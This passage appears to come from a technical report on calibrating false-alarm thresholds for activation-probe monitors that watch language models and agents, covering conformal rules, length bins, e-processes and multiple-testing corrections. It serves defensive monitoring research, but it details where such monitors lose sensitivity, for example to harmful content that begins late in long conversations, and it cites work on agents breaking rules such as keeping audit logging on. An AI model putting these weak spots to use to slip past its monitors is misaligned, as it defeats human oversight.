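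An operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold for months may want more confidence in that particular threshold. The order-statistic rule provides it, by keeping the probability that the true FPR exceeds $\alpha$ at or below a chosen $\delta$. It comes from *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), and Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply it to the maxima of AI agents' runs. The threshold $Z_{(k)}$ is too low only if at least $k$ of the $n$ maxima fall below the true $(1-\alpha)$ quantile. If the units are independent, each does so with a probability of at most $1-\alpha$, so

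$$\Pr\left[R_0(Z_{(k)}) > \alpha\right] \le \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{n-j}$$

The operator picks the smallest $k$ for which the right-hand side is at most $\delta$. With 2,000 inputs, $\alpha$ = 1% and $\delta$ = 5%, the threshold is the 13th highest maximum instead of the 20th. The average FPR drops to 0.65%, and the monitor catches somewhat fewer harmful inputs.

The same formula gives the smallest usable sample. The highest threshold on offer is the highest of the $n$ maxima, and that is too low only if every unit fell below the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile. As *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, if the highest value can't meet the requirement, no other can. So $(1-\alpha)^n$ must be at most $\delta$, which means

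$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

The conformal rule needs $k \le n$, or $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$.

| Permitted FPR per unit | Smallest sample, conformal rule | Smallest sample, order-statistic rule with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 |

With fewer units, both rules return an infinite threshold, and the operator has to collect more data or extrapolate the tail with an extreme-value model. Gao had 23 independent benign units for one set of web tasks, too few even for a permitted FPR of 10%, which requires at least 29. The threshold was therefore infinite, so the lack of false alarms was not evidence of the monitor's quality.

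At these minimum sample sizes, a single unusual input sets the threshold. For an FPR limit of 1% with 95% confidence, a threshold set from 299 inputs has an average FPR of only 0.33%. With 10,000 inputs, the average is 0.84%, which is closer to the limit, so the monitor detects more.

The confidence guarantee requires independent units, and Gao notes that exchangeability alone isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether all of a day's traffic comes from chemists or from cooks. The inputs from one day are exchangeable, and the conformal average holds for the next input that day. But a threshold set on a day when only cooks send inputs gives no confidence about the FPR over chemists and cooks together, however many inputs the operator collected.

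Under either rule, the operator has to choose the probes, the layer and the aggregation rule before looking at the calibration maxima. An operator who tries ten aggregation rules and keeps the one with the lowest threshold has fitted the monitor to the calibration inputs, and new benign inputs will trigger it more often than those did.

Tied scores can also break the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose a monitor rounds its scores to two decimal places, and 5% of benign maxima come out as 1.00. For a permitted FPR of 1%, both rules set the threshold at 1.00. Alarming on scores of at least 1.00 would give an FPR of 5%. Alarming only on scores above 1.00 preserves the guarantee, but the monitor then never alarms. Storing more decimal places avoids this loss of sensitivity. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a warning system for language-model agents, gets the effect of a strict comparison by raising its threshold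 to the next number the computer can represent.

Neither guarantee covers harmful inputs. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this gap for a probe that reads the internal states of a robot's control model. They look for thresholds that, with joint confidence $1-\delta$, keep the FPR at or below $\alpha$ and catch at least a fraction $\beta$ of failures before they happen. Calibration therefore requires both failed and successful runs.

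The guarantees also fail when deployment inputs differ from calibration inputs. Gao saw a threshold set for a 10% false alarm rate produce a rate of 18.7% under such a mismatch. A change in input length is enough to make the guarantees fail.

### When long inputs set off most of the false alarms

Suppose that 90% of benign inputs have 1,000 tokens and 10% have 100,000, and that all scores are independent and standard normal. An operator who pools the maxima and aims for an FPR of 1% gets a threshold of 4.76.

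| Tokens per input | Share of inputs | FPR at 4.76 | Share of false alarms | Threshold for an FPR of 1% at this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.10% | 9% | 4.26 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.1% | 91% | 5.20 |

The overall FPR is 1%, as intended, but someone who works with long documents gets a false alarm on one in eleven. For short inputs, the threshold is half a standard deviation higher than necessary, so the monitor misses some harmful inputs it could have caught. If long inputs grow from 10% to 20% of traffic, the overall FPR rises to 1.9%, even if the FPR for each length stays the same.

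### Length bins

The simplest remedy is to sort benign inputs into bins by length and calibrate each bin separately. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026), a particle-physics paper that bins its data by energy, calls this general method Mondrian conformal prediction. If calibration and future inputs are exchangeable within every bin, the conformal guarantee holds in every bin.

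*How Short Is Too Short?* tested separate calibration at each length on detectors of AI-generated text, with a permitted FPR of 5% and six lengths from 10 to 200 tokens. Averaged across 300 random splits of the data, the FPR was between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector and length. A single bin for all texts of 10 to 100 tokens worked much less well. With this bin, the detector Binoculars had an FPR of 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100. A monitor that takes the maximum over tokens instead of the average would usually have a higher FPR on longer texts, but a wide bin would hide the difference in the same way.

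Texts of the same length can still have different false-alarm rates. *How Short Is Too Short?* calibrated a threshold on mixed sources, and at 50 tokens that threshold flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news items. An operator who wants to protect each kind of user from false alarms therefore needs to bin inputs by topic or source as well as length, which leaves fewer inputs in each bin.

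Setting thresholds this way takes a lot of benign data. *IdeaLens* (2026), which detects AI-generated ideas in long documents, has 80,000 human documents for calibration, 10,000 in each of eight formats. It sets a threshold only where the expected number of false positives in the calibration data is at least 25. The pooled documents are enough for a target of 0.03%, but a single format is enough only for 0.25%. A monitor with five length bins needs at least 29,950 benign inputs to meet a target of 0.05% with 95% confidence in each bin. Even then, the chance that all five thresholds meet the target could be as low as 75%. The bin for long inputs needs as many as any other, although long benign inputs are usually the hardest to collect.

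*How Short Is Too Short?* points out that replacing fixed bins with the calibration inputs closest in length to each new input breaks exchangeability, because the new input's length determines which inputs it is compared with. The mismatch may be small in practice, but the proof no longer applies.

Bins also require the operator to know the text's length in advance, which is impossible while a model is still writing. Suppose a monitor uses the threshold for 1,000 tokens until the text reaches that length, then the one for 10,000, then the one for 100,000. Each threshold would give an FPR of 1% if it applied from the start. But a text that reaches 100,000 tokens is tested against all three, and in the normal example its total FPR is 2.8%. The operator can prevent this by calibrating the whole schedule of thresholds together.

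### Thresholds that vary with position or length

Research on robots offers a way to do that. *Foresight* (2026) uses successful runs to estimate the mean score $\mu_t$ at each step $t$ and a typical deviation $\sigma_t$. It then finds the largest standardised score in each calibration run:

$$R_i = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(i)}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

If $\hat q$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of these maxima, the threshold at step $t$ is $\mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t$. A run crosses this threshold at some step exactly when its $R_i$ exceeds $\hat q$, so the calibration still uses one maximum per run.

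*Foresight* estimates the means and the quantile from the same runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) computes the means on one set of runs and the maximum deviations on another. The separation matters because each run used to compute a mean pulls the mean towards itself, which makes that run's deviation slightly too small.

Standardising by position corrects for scores that drift upwards or become more variable later in a text, as activation statistics do. It doesn't remove the effect of length. If harmless scores have the same distribution at every position, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are constant, so the moving threshold is too, and long inputs again cause most of the false alarms.

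To correct for length, the operator can standardise each input's maximum $M$ by its number of tokens $N$:

$$\frac{M-a(N)}{b(N)}$$

Here $a(N)$ and $b(N)$ describe the typical size and spread of benign maxima at that length. With exponential tails, $a(N)$ rises in proportion to $\ln N$. If the operator fits both functions on separate data and then applies either calibration rule to the standardised maxima, the overall guarantee holds even if the fit is poor. A good fit also spreads the false alarms evenly across lengths. A streaming monitor must apply the same schedule to every text from its first token, so the operator calibrates on the highest standardised value each text reaches.

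A formula without that last calibration step is risky. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, studied an assistant that compares each message with $N$ stored memories and speaks up if the best match is good enough. Fixed similarity thresholds that gave 5% false alarms with 8 memories gave 84% to 100% with 2,048. One deployed plugin standardises the scores and raises its threshold with the size of the store:

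$$\tau(N) = \max\left(2,\sqrt{2\ln 2N}\right)+0.5$$

This increases from 2.85 at 8 memories to 4.58 at 2,048, about as fast as the maximum of independent normal scores. Yet with 2,048 memories the plugin still triggered on 57% of the messages that opened a session. It measures both similarity of meaning and word overlap, and the highest irrelevant score grew much faster for word overlap, so no single formula could fit both.

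Chen and Wang instead ran the user's earlier messages against the same 2,048 memories and ranked the new message's highest score among theirs, so every reference score was a maximum over the same number of comparisons. The assistant spoke up on 6% to 8% of session-opening messages once the store held about 20 memories. The method lost its calibration on another dataset, where the reference messages came from a different conversation. An operator of an activation monitor could use a similar method by cutting long benign texts to the length of the new input, but this works only if the opening of a long text resembles a complete short one.

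### A calibration that runs out of long examples

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) sets cutoffs by conversation length in a related problem, finding the messages that lead an AI agent to break a rule, such as an instruction to keep audit logging on. The method scores each message, rather than activations, by removing that message alone and measuring how far the log-odds of the forbidden action fall. A longer conversation has more harmless messages that could produce a large drop by chance.

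Chidichimo deleted messages from harmless conversations to find out how large such accidents get. He subtracted the median drop $m$ in each conversation from each drop $r_i$, then divided by the median absolute deviation $a$. He kept the largest result in each conversation, and the cutoff $k(N)$ for conversations of $N$ messages is the 95% quantile of these maxima. In a new conversation, a drop counts as unusually large if it exceeds $m+k(N)\,a$.

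| Messages | Harmless conversations | Cutoff $k(N)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 840 | 6.04 |
| 30 | 840 | 9.29 |
| 50 | 840 | 11.76 |
| 100 | 140 | 10.52 |
| 200 | 70 | 9.40 |
| 500 | 9 | 5.28 |

The cutoff rises with conversation length up to 50 messages, as theory predicts for a maximum over more values. Beyond that it falls, but the number of examples also shrinks. The longest conversations also come from only two of the four task types, so the table can't show how much of the fall comes from sampling error and how much from the change in tasks.

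The last row is unreliable in any case, because its 95% quantile is just the highest of nine values. That value has a 63% chance of lying below the true quantile, and a new harmless conversation would exceed it about 10% of the time. The conformal rule needs at least 19 examples to set a finite cutoff. Chidichimo acknowledges that nine examples give especially limited precision.

For lengths between the rows, the method interpolates in $\log N$. This gives a plausible cutoff of 7.43 at 16 messages. At 300 messages it would give about 7.6, which is lower than the cutoff for 30, and harmless messages would probably exceed it more often. An operator who expects maxima to grow with length could prevent the cutoff from falling, which would keep it at 11.76 from 50 messages onwards, though even that might be too low at 500.

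Messages can also enter the list of suspects by routes that the cutoff doesn't control, and Chidichimo claims no error rate for the whole list or for other kinds of conversation.

### Monitoring without a known length

No calibration set contains a conversation as long as the longest one still to come. E-processes offer a guarantee that holds at every length at once. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose average on harmless data is at most 1. As *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains, if each new observation supplies an e-value, given everything before it, their running product $M_t$ is an e-process. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then states that

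$$\Pr\left(\sup_t M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

A gambling analogy shows why. A gambler starts with $1 and can make only fair or unfavourable bets. If the gambler stops on reaching $100, the expected wealth is still at most $1, so the chance of reaching $100 can't exceed 1%, however long the game lasts. By the same argument, a monitor that alarms when $M_t$ reaches 100 has an FPR of at most 1% per conversation. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) applies this argument to hidden statistical marks in AI-generated text and notes that the operator may stop at any time and for any reason.

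The standard e-value is a likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is the token score that CUSUM adds up. In the earlier example of harmful passages that raise scores by 1, the logarithm of $M_t$ is therefore the running sum of $x-\tfrac12$ over the tokens' scores $x$. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold for this sum is $\ln 100$, or 4.6, for inputs of any length, whereas the CUSUM threshold was 9.6 for 1,000 tokens and 16.6 for a million.

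The lower threshold is possible because the e-process never resets to zero. Each harmless token lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, so after 1,000 harmless tokens the sum is about −500. A harmful passage of 50 tokens then adds about 25, far too little to reach the threshold. This e-process therefore suits conversations that are harmful from the start but misses those that turn harmful later.

A monitor can divide its initial stake among all possible starting points. If passages that begin at token $j$ get a share of $1/(j(j+1))$, the shares add up to 1 and the total is still an e-process, so the guarantee still covers conversations of unlimited length. But sensitivity declines as the conversation goes on. A passage that begins at token 1,000 must add about 18.4 to raise an alarm by itself, which the 50-token passage usually does. At token 1,000,000, the same passage must add 32.2 and usually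 falls short.

If the operator can commit to a maximum length, the threshold of $1/\alpha$ is stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives lower thresholds for that case, with the warning that the error rate may exceed the permitted level if monitoring continues past the chosen length.

All of this depends on knowing the distribution of harmless scores. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses an e-process to monitor groups of AI agents and states that the bound holds if the null model is true. For activation scores, the operator has to estimate that model, and small errors matter. If harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the bound on the FPR in the example above rises from 1% to 13%. The harmless chemistry lecture that sets off CUSUM would also set off this monitor after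 roughly 50 tokens.

Even when the null model is correct, its guarantee may not cover the event that matters. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses an e-process to decide when a model can stop reasoning and answer. Ville's inequality limits how often the method falsely detects a drift in its signal, but not how often stopping early leads to a wrong answer.

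Sadhuka and colleagues had to estimate the likelihood ratio to predict whether an agent's run would fail. At each step, they train a classifier to predict failure from the scores so far and convert its odds into an estimated ratio. With a version of Ville's threshold, the FPR exceeded the permitted rate on two of three datasets, probably because of errors in these estimates. They therefore treat the estimated ratio as an ordinary score, record its maximum over each successful run in a separate calibration set, and apply the order-statistic rule to those maxima. Errors in the estimated ratio then reduce sensitivity but don't raise the FPR above the permitted rate. However, the guarantee no longer covers runs of unlimited length, and it again requires calibration runs that resemble those in deployment, including in length.

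## Multiple-testing rules for monitors that watch many concepts

An operator can hold the false positive rate (FPR) per input at a chosen level by calibrating on the highest score over all tokens and concepts. But if the concepts' raw scores share one threshold, a single concept whose scores run high on benign inputs can cause nearly all the false alarms and make the monitor insensitive to the others.

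Suppose a monitor watches 100 concepts on inputs of 1,000 tokens, and all harmless scores are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are normal for 99 concepts and follow a shifted exponential distribution for the other, exceeding $x$ with probability $e^{-(x+1)}$. An FPR of 0.1% per input then requires a shared threshold of 12.8. The normal concepts practically never reach it, so practically all false alarms come from the exponential concept. The monitor misses a harmful token that scores 8 for one of the normal concepts, although fewer than one in $10^{15}$ harmless tokens would score that high for that concept. Standardising the scores can't help, because they all have the same mean and standard deviation already.

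If each concept instead gets its own threshold and an equal share of the budget, the thresholds are 5.6 for the 99 normal concepts and 17.4 for the exponential one. This makes the monitor much more sensitive to the normal concepts and somewhat less sensitive to the exponential one.

FPRs also vary widely between categories in filters that read text. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested commercial and open filters on harmless legal prompts sorted by risk category. On one set of prompts, Bedrock Guardrail had an FPR of 40% in one category and zero in several others.

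### Putting concepts on a common scale

To fix this, the monitor compares each concept with its own null distribution. It ranks the concept's highest score in a new input against the concept's highest score in each of $n$ benign calibration inputs. The rank gives a p-value, by the formula that subset scanning uses for single neurons. The monitor then takes the smallest p-value over all concepts. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, define a valid p-value as one that falls at or below any level $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$ when there is no effect. A p-value of 0.001 is therefore equally rare for every concept on harmless inputs, however heavy the tail of its scores.

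With $n$ benign inputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so testing one concept at a level of 0.001% takes either at least 99,999 benign inputs or a model of the tail.

### Dividing 0.1% among 100 concepts

With 100 p-values per input, each needs a stricter cutoff than the FPR allowed for the whole input. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. If the set covers every concept on one harmless input, this rate equals the FPR per input. The table shows how four rules limit it to 0.1%.

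| Rule | Cutoff for a concept's p-value | Assumption about the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.001% | None |
| Šidák | 0.0010005% | Independent |
| Holm | 0.001% for the smallest, 0.00101% for the next, up to 0.1% for the largest | None |
| Westfall–Young | The 0.1% quantile of the smallest p-value on benign inputs | Concepts vary together as they do in the calibration data |

The Bonferroni correction divides the false-alarm budget by the number of concepts. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that the overall limit then holds no matter how the concepts' scores depend on each other. *TextSeal* (2026), a detector of hidden marks in AI-generated text, uses the correction to limit false accusations in documents of any length. When it searches for several marked stretches at once, it multiplies the p-value by the number of ways to choose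 them and by the largest number of stretches allowed. By the same rule, a monitor that searched 100 concepts singly and in pairs would multiply a pair's p-value by 9,900, which is the 4,950 possible pairs times the maximum of two concepts.

The Šidák correction uses the exact per-look rate for independent looks instead of dividing the budget by 100. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that this requires independent detectors, and that its own detectors have no known property that could substitute for independence. The choice hardly matters at such a low rate, because Šidák's FPR would be 0.10005% even with the worst possible dependence.

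Holm's rule tests the p-values from smallest to largest, loosens the cutoff after each one that passes, and stops at the first one that fails. Its first cutoff is the same as Bonferroni's, so if any single crossing blocks the input, both rules block the same inputs. Holm's rule sometimes flags more concepts in an input that has already raised an alarm, which could help a reviewer.

Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, compared these rules for product experiments at Spotify. In his simulations, Holm and Bonferroni were equally likely to detect at least one effect. But in 1,296 real experiments, Holm would have led to launches in 27.7% of comparisons and Bonferroni in 23.1%. The difference probably arises because a launch requires a significant improvement, and under Holm a significant deterioration in one measure can loosen the test for another. In a monitor that blocks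 on any crossing, loosening the other tests would not change the decision, because the first crossing already triggers a block.

For the 99 normal concepts above, Bonferroni gives a threshold of 5.61 standard deviations. If the monitor watched only one such concept and allowed it the whole 0.1% false-alarm rate, the threshold would be 4.75, so watching 100 concepts raises it by 0.86.

The shares don't have to be equal. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Rank*, write the bound with a separate rate for each test, and it holds as long as the rates add up to no more than the total budget. An operator might give half of the 0.1% to five grave concepts, such as biological weapons, and the other half to the remaining 95. If all 100 concepts have normal scores, the result is:

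| Concepts | Budget per concept | Threshold | Chance of catching a token that averages 5.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 100, equal shares | 0.001% | 5.61 | 50% |
| Each of 5 grave concepts | 0.01% | 5.20 | 66% |
| Each of the other 95 | 0.00053% | 5.72 | 46% |

The serious concepts gain much more sensitivity than each of the others loses, because a normal tail falls so steeply that halving a small false-alarm budget raises the threshold only slightly. The operator has to fix the budget shares, along with the probes and the aggregation rule, before looking at the calibration maxima.

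The number of ways to divide the false-alarm budget depends on how the monitor combines concepts. Schultzberg argues that a product experiment should correct only for measures that can trigger a launch on their own, not for safeguards that must all pass. The same reasoning applies to the logical rules in *GAVEL*. If a monitor combines 100 concepts into 20 rules, and each rule requires all of its concepts to cross their thresholds, Bonferroni divides the budget by 20. A rule that contains an "or" counts once for each alternative.

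### Using the overlap between concepts

Bonferroni uses only part of the false-alarm budget when concepts overlap. In the earlier example, where 100 concepts amount to ten distinct tests, a cutoff of 0.001% produces false alarms on only 0.01% of harmless inputs. The cutoff could be ten times looser, which would lower the threshold for normal scores from 5.61 to 5.20.

In 1993, Peter Westfall and Stanley Young proposed a way to recover this loss. Their method repeatedly resamples data in which no effect exists, runs all the tests each time and records the most extreme result. The cutoff is a quantile of those results, so it reflects the dependence between the tests. Dudbridge and Gusnanto did this by shuffling the labels in their genetic data. For a monitor, benign inputs can replace the resampled data.

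One version, called max-T, records the highest raw score. Timans and colleagues observe that several researchers in conformal prediction have used it without recognising it as Westfall and Young's method. Calibrating on the largest score in the table of tokens and concepts also uses this version. Max-T needs scores on comparable scales, which is why the exponential concept above causes a problem. The other version, min-P, avoids this problem by recording the smallest p-value instead.

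Timans and colleagues adapted min-P to conformal prediction and called the result max-rank. The method ranks each concept's scores among the calibration inputs, keeps each input's highest rank and takes a quantile of those ranks. It then converts that quantile into a separate score threshold for each concept.

The method was tested on prediction intervals meant to cover several quantities at once 90% of the time. A higher threshold makes these intervals wider. With 16 product prices and no correction, the intervals covered all 16 only 50% of the time. Bonferroni covered them 96% of the time with an average width of 794, and max-rank covered them 90% of the time with an average width of 564. With three measures of website traffic, the average width was 53.8 for max-T, 46.7 for Bonferroni, and 32.3 for max-rank. That dataset was small, and the widths varied considerably between trials.

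Joint calibration also helped in a study where successive tests share most of their data. In *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026) simulated a health monitor that checks smartphone data for changes every day. The target was a 10% chance of any false alarm in seven days.

| Rule | False alarm within seven days | Detection, one feature | Detection, ten features |
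|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff calibrated on the smallest p-value | 8–10% | 52% | 74% |
| Bonferroni | 4–5% | 33% | 52% |

The detection rates are for a shift of one standard deviation. Šidák gave the same rates as Bonferroni. The comparison favours joint calibration because the simulated harmless test data came from the same distribution as the data used to set the cutoff.

Max-rank needs many calibration samples when the budget is small. With independent tests, Timans and colleagues needed about 100 calibration samples per test to hold a 5% error rate. Suppose an operator has 100 concepts, a 0.1% budget, and 999 benign inputs, the minimum for calibrating a single maximum. Some input holds the highest rank for each concept, so max-rank sets each concept's threshold at its highest benign score. A new harmless input has a 0.1% chance of exceeding each threshold, so if the concepts are independent,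 the FPR per input is 9.5%. Reaching 0.1% takes about 100,000 inputs, as many as Bonferroni needs.

The operator needs fewer calibration inputs if they are split into two parts. The operator uses the first part to fit a tail model to each concept's maxima, which converts any score into an approximate p-value. For each input in the second part, which must contain at least 999 inputs, the operator takes the smallest approximate p-value across concepts. The conformal rule then sets the cutoff from these values. If the model fits one concept badly, that concept causes more or less than its share of the false alarms, but the total false-alarm rate stays within 0.1% on average.

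### When most alarms are false anyway

Even when the FPR is low, most alarms can be false. Suppose one input in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful inputs with an FPR of 0.05% per input. Out of 10 million inputs, 100 are harmful and the monitor detects 90 of them. It also flags about 5,000 harmless inputs, so only 1.8% of its alarms are true.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of alarms that are false, here about 98%. To reach an FDR of 10% with the same detection rate, the monitor could flag only ten harmless inputs in 10 million, an FPR of 0.0001%. It is easier to reduce false alarms by adding a second monitor to check the first one's alarms. If the second monitor dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones, 81 true alarms and 50 false ones remain.

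The family-wise error rate suits automatic blocking, because every wrongly blocked input harms a particular user whether or not the other alarms are correct. Schultzberg makes the same argument for product decisions, where each false positive leads a team to launch something useless. The FDR suits a queue for human review, where a false alarm mainly wastes a reviewer's time. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* gives the example of a bank that reviews suspicious transactions by hand. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks the alarms in such a queue without suppressing any or changing the monitor's original decisions.

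The usual way to control the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. For a batch of $N$ inputs, it sorts their p-values from smallest to largest and finds

$$k^* = \max\left\{k : p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{N}\,\alpha\right\}$$

It then flags the $k^*$ inputs with the smallest p-values. The cutoff loosens when a batch contains more small p-values, because when more inputs are flagged, more of them can be false alarms without the share of false alarms among them rising above $\alpha$.

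In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to an invented example with 50 categories of prompts and an FDR limit of 5%. The sixth-smallest p-value is 0.002, below its cutoff of 0.006, and the seventh is 0.008, above its cutoff of 0.007. No later p-value passes, so the procedure flags six categories. Ba writes that Bonferroni would flag only one, but the five smallest p-values are all below the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.001, so it would flag five, one fewer than Benjamini–Hochberg.

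In the batch of 10 million inputs, an FDR limit of 10% gives the $k$-th smallest p-value a cutoff of $k/10^8$. If the procedure flags 100 inputs, the cutoff is one in a million. About 90 of those alarms would be true and 10 false if detection stayed at 90%. P-values that small require at least 999,999 benign calibration inputs or a tail model.

### The dependence condition

Benjamini–Hochberg controls the FDR if the p-values are independent or have a property called positive regression dependence on a subset. Roughly, this property means that a high p-value for one harmless input doesn't make high p-values elsewhere less likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it using sets of outcomes in which raising any of an outcome's p-values gives another outcome in the set. For every such set and every harmless input, the probability that the outcome is in the set,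 given that input's p-value, must never fall as that p-value rises.

P-values from a shared calibration set are dependent. If the harmless inputs in the set happen to have low scores, every new input looks more suspicious than it should. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that this dependence is of the permitted kind if the harmless test inputs are independent of each other and of the calibration data. The FDR is then at most $\alpha$ times the share of test inputs that are harmless.

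Other procedures are less robust. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains anything unusual. When batches have three times as many inputs as the calibration set, the method gives false alarms on 20.5% of harmless batches instead of 5%.

The FDR guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, like the conformal guarantee for a single threshold. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* raises the p-values to get a guarantee that holds with 90% confidence for the particular set in use. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. This increase is a serious handicap for a monitor looking for very rare events.

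An operator can use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure however the p-values depend on one another. It divides $\alpha$ by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$, which makes every cutoff about 17 times stricter for 10 million inputs.

### Alarms in a continuous stream

Benjamini–Hochberg needs the whole batch before it can flag anything. It would suit a daily audit of logs, but a monitor that must decide on each input as it arrives needs an online version. Limiting the family-wise error rate over a whole long stream isn't practical either, because it leaves very few detections, as Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) explain in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*.

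The first online method, alpha-investing, treats the permitted error as money. The monitor starts with a small sum, spends some on each test and earns more whenever it raises an alarm. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) introduced two methods, LOND and LORD, that were the first with a guarantee for the FDR itself. In the form that Rebjock and colleagues describe, LORD picks a cutoff $\alpha_t$ for each input's p-value so that at every time $T$

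$$\frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\dots+\alpha_T}{\max(R(T),\,1)} \le \alpha$$

where $R(T)$ is the number of alarms so far. The numerator is an upper estimate of the number of false alarms, because a harmless input crosses its cutoff with probability at most $\alpha_t$.

In the stream with one harmful input in 100,000, 100 alarms among 10 million inputs would allow an average cutoff of one in a million, the same as in the batch. But LORD's cutoffs shrink towards zero between alarms, so after a long period without one, even an extreme score may fail to raise an alarm. This is called alpha-death. In simulations by Rebjock and colleagues, LORD and two later methods, SAFFRON and ADDIS, all lost power as anomalies became rare. The later methods improve on LORD mainly when more than half the observations are anomalies, a far higher share than a safety monitor sees.

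Rebjock and colleagues solve the problem by giving older decisions less weight. At each step, they multiply the weight of past tests and alarms by a factor $\delta$ slightly below 1. The limit applies to the weighted totals, with a small constant $\eta$ added to the number of alarms. When no alarms occur, a constant cutoff of $\alpha\eta(1-\delta)$ satisfies the limit indefinitely. With $\alpha$ = 10%, $\eta$ = 1 and a memory of about a million inputs, that cutoff is one in 10 million. The guarantee mostly covers recent alarms rather than the whole history.

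Dependence between p-values is a greater problem in online testing. The original guarantees for LORD and SAFFRON required independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends them to positive dependence between nearby tests, which might hold for messages in one conversation. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) shows that ordinary conformal p-values don't meet the requirements, because they all share one calibration set. Its method updates the calibration set after each observation, which makes the p-values of harmless observations independent if the data are exchangeable. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package that supports both batch and online testing.

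### Is Bonferroni too strict?

Ba's simulation gives the most striking numbers against Bonferroni, but it concerns data drift (changes in the mix of inputs that a deployed system receives) and involves no activation probes. It monitors 20 features, five of which have drifted.

| Rule | Share of drifted features found | FDR |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99.8% | 26.2% |
| Bonferroni | 61.2% | 0.1% |
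| Benjamini–Hochberg | 91.2% | 4.8% |

The results don't fit the stated design. Testing 15 unchanged features at the 5% level gives an average of 0.75 false alarms alongside five true ones, which implies an uncorrected FDR of at most about 13%. The gap between the two corrections also looks too large. A test that detects 99.8% of equally drifted features at the 5% level should still detect about 96% at Bonferroni's 0.25% level. Benjamini–Hochberg should detect more than Bonferroni here, but the difference should probably be far smaller than 30 percentage points.

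Schultzberg's simulations give a more moderate picture. They use eight measures and count how often each rule finds at least one effect.

| Measures with an effect | Correlation between measures | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| 8 of 8 | 0.95 | 26.6% | 39.6% |

When only one of the eight measures has an effect, the two rules differ by less than one percentage point. By analogy, Bonferroni loses little power when a harmful input strongly triggers one concept, and more when it moderately raises many overlapping concepts.

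An operator could use Benjamini–Hochberg across the concepts of one input even when an alarm blocks the input. On a harmless input every flagged concept is a false alarm, so the FDR equals the probability of any alarm. The procedure limits this probability to $\alpha$ if the concepts are positively dependent. Probes for opposite concepts, such as refusal and compliance, could violate that condition, and the FPR with 100 concepts could then be up to 5.2 times the target.

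Schultzberg also defends Bonferroni because about 70% of product changes have no effect, so a looser cutoff mostly adds false positives. This argument also applies to blocking, where nearly all inputs are harmless. It is weaker for a review queue, where an FDR limit forces a stricter cutoff than operators usually choose. In the example with 10 million inputs, an FDR of 10% required an FPR 500 times lower than 0.05%.

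The size of the correction depends on the number of tests. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studied models that decline to answer when their error rate might be too high. With five groups of questions, the error rate stayed within its limit in all 500 trials with or without the Bonferroni correction, so the correction only made the model answer less often. With 57 subjects, removing the correction raised the share of violations from 0.6% to 14.0%, although the model answered almost nothing in either case.

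Bonferroni also makes a monitor easier to maintain. Schultzberg values it because each measure keeps its own error budget and its own schedule of tests. An operator who retrains the probe for one concept can recalibrate that probe alone, whereas a jointly calibrated cutoff would have to be reset because it depends on all 100 probes. If the operator holds back part of the 0.1% from the start, they can also add a concept later without changing the existing thresholds.

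## Experiments that compare ways of combining token and concept scores

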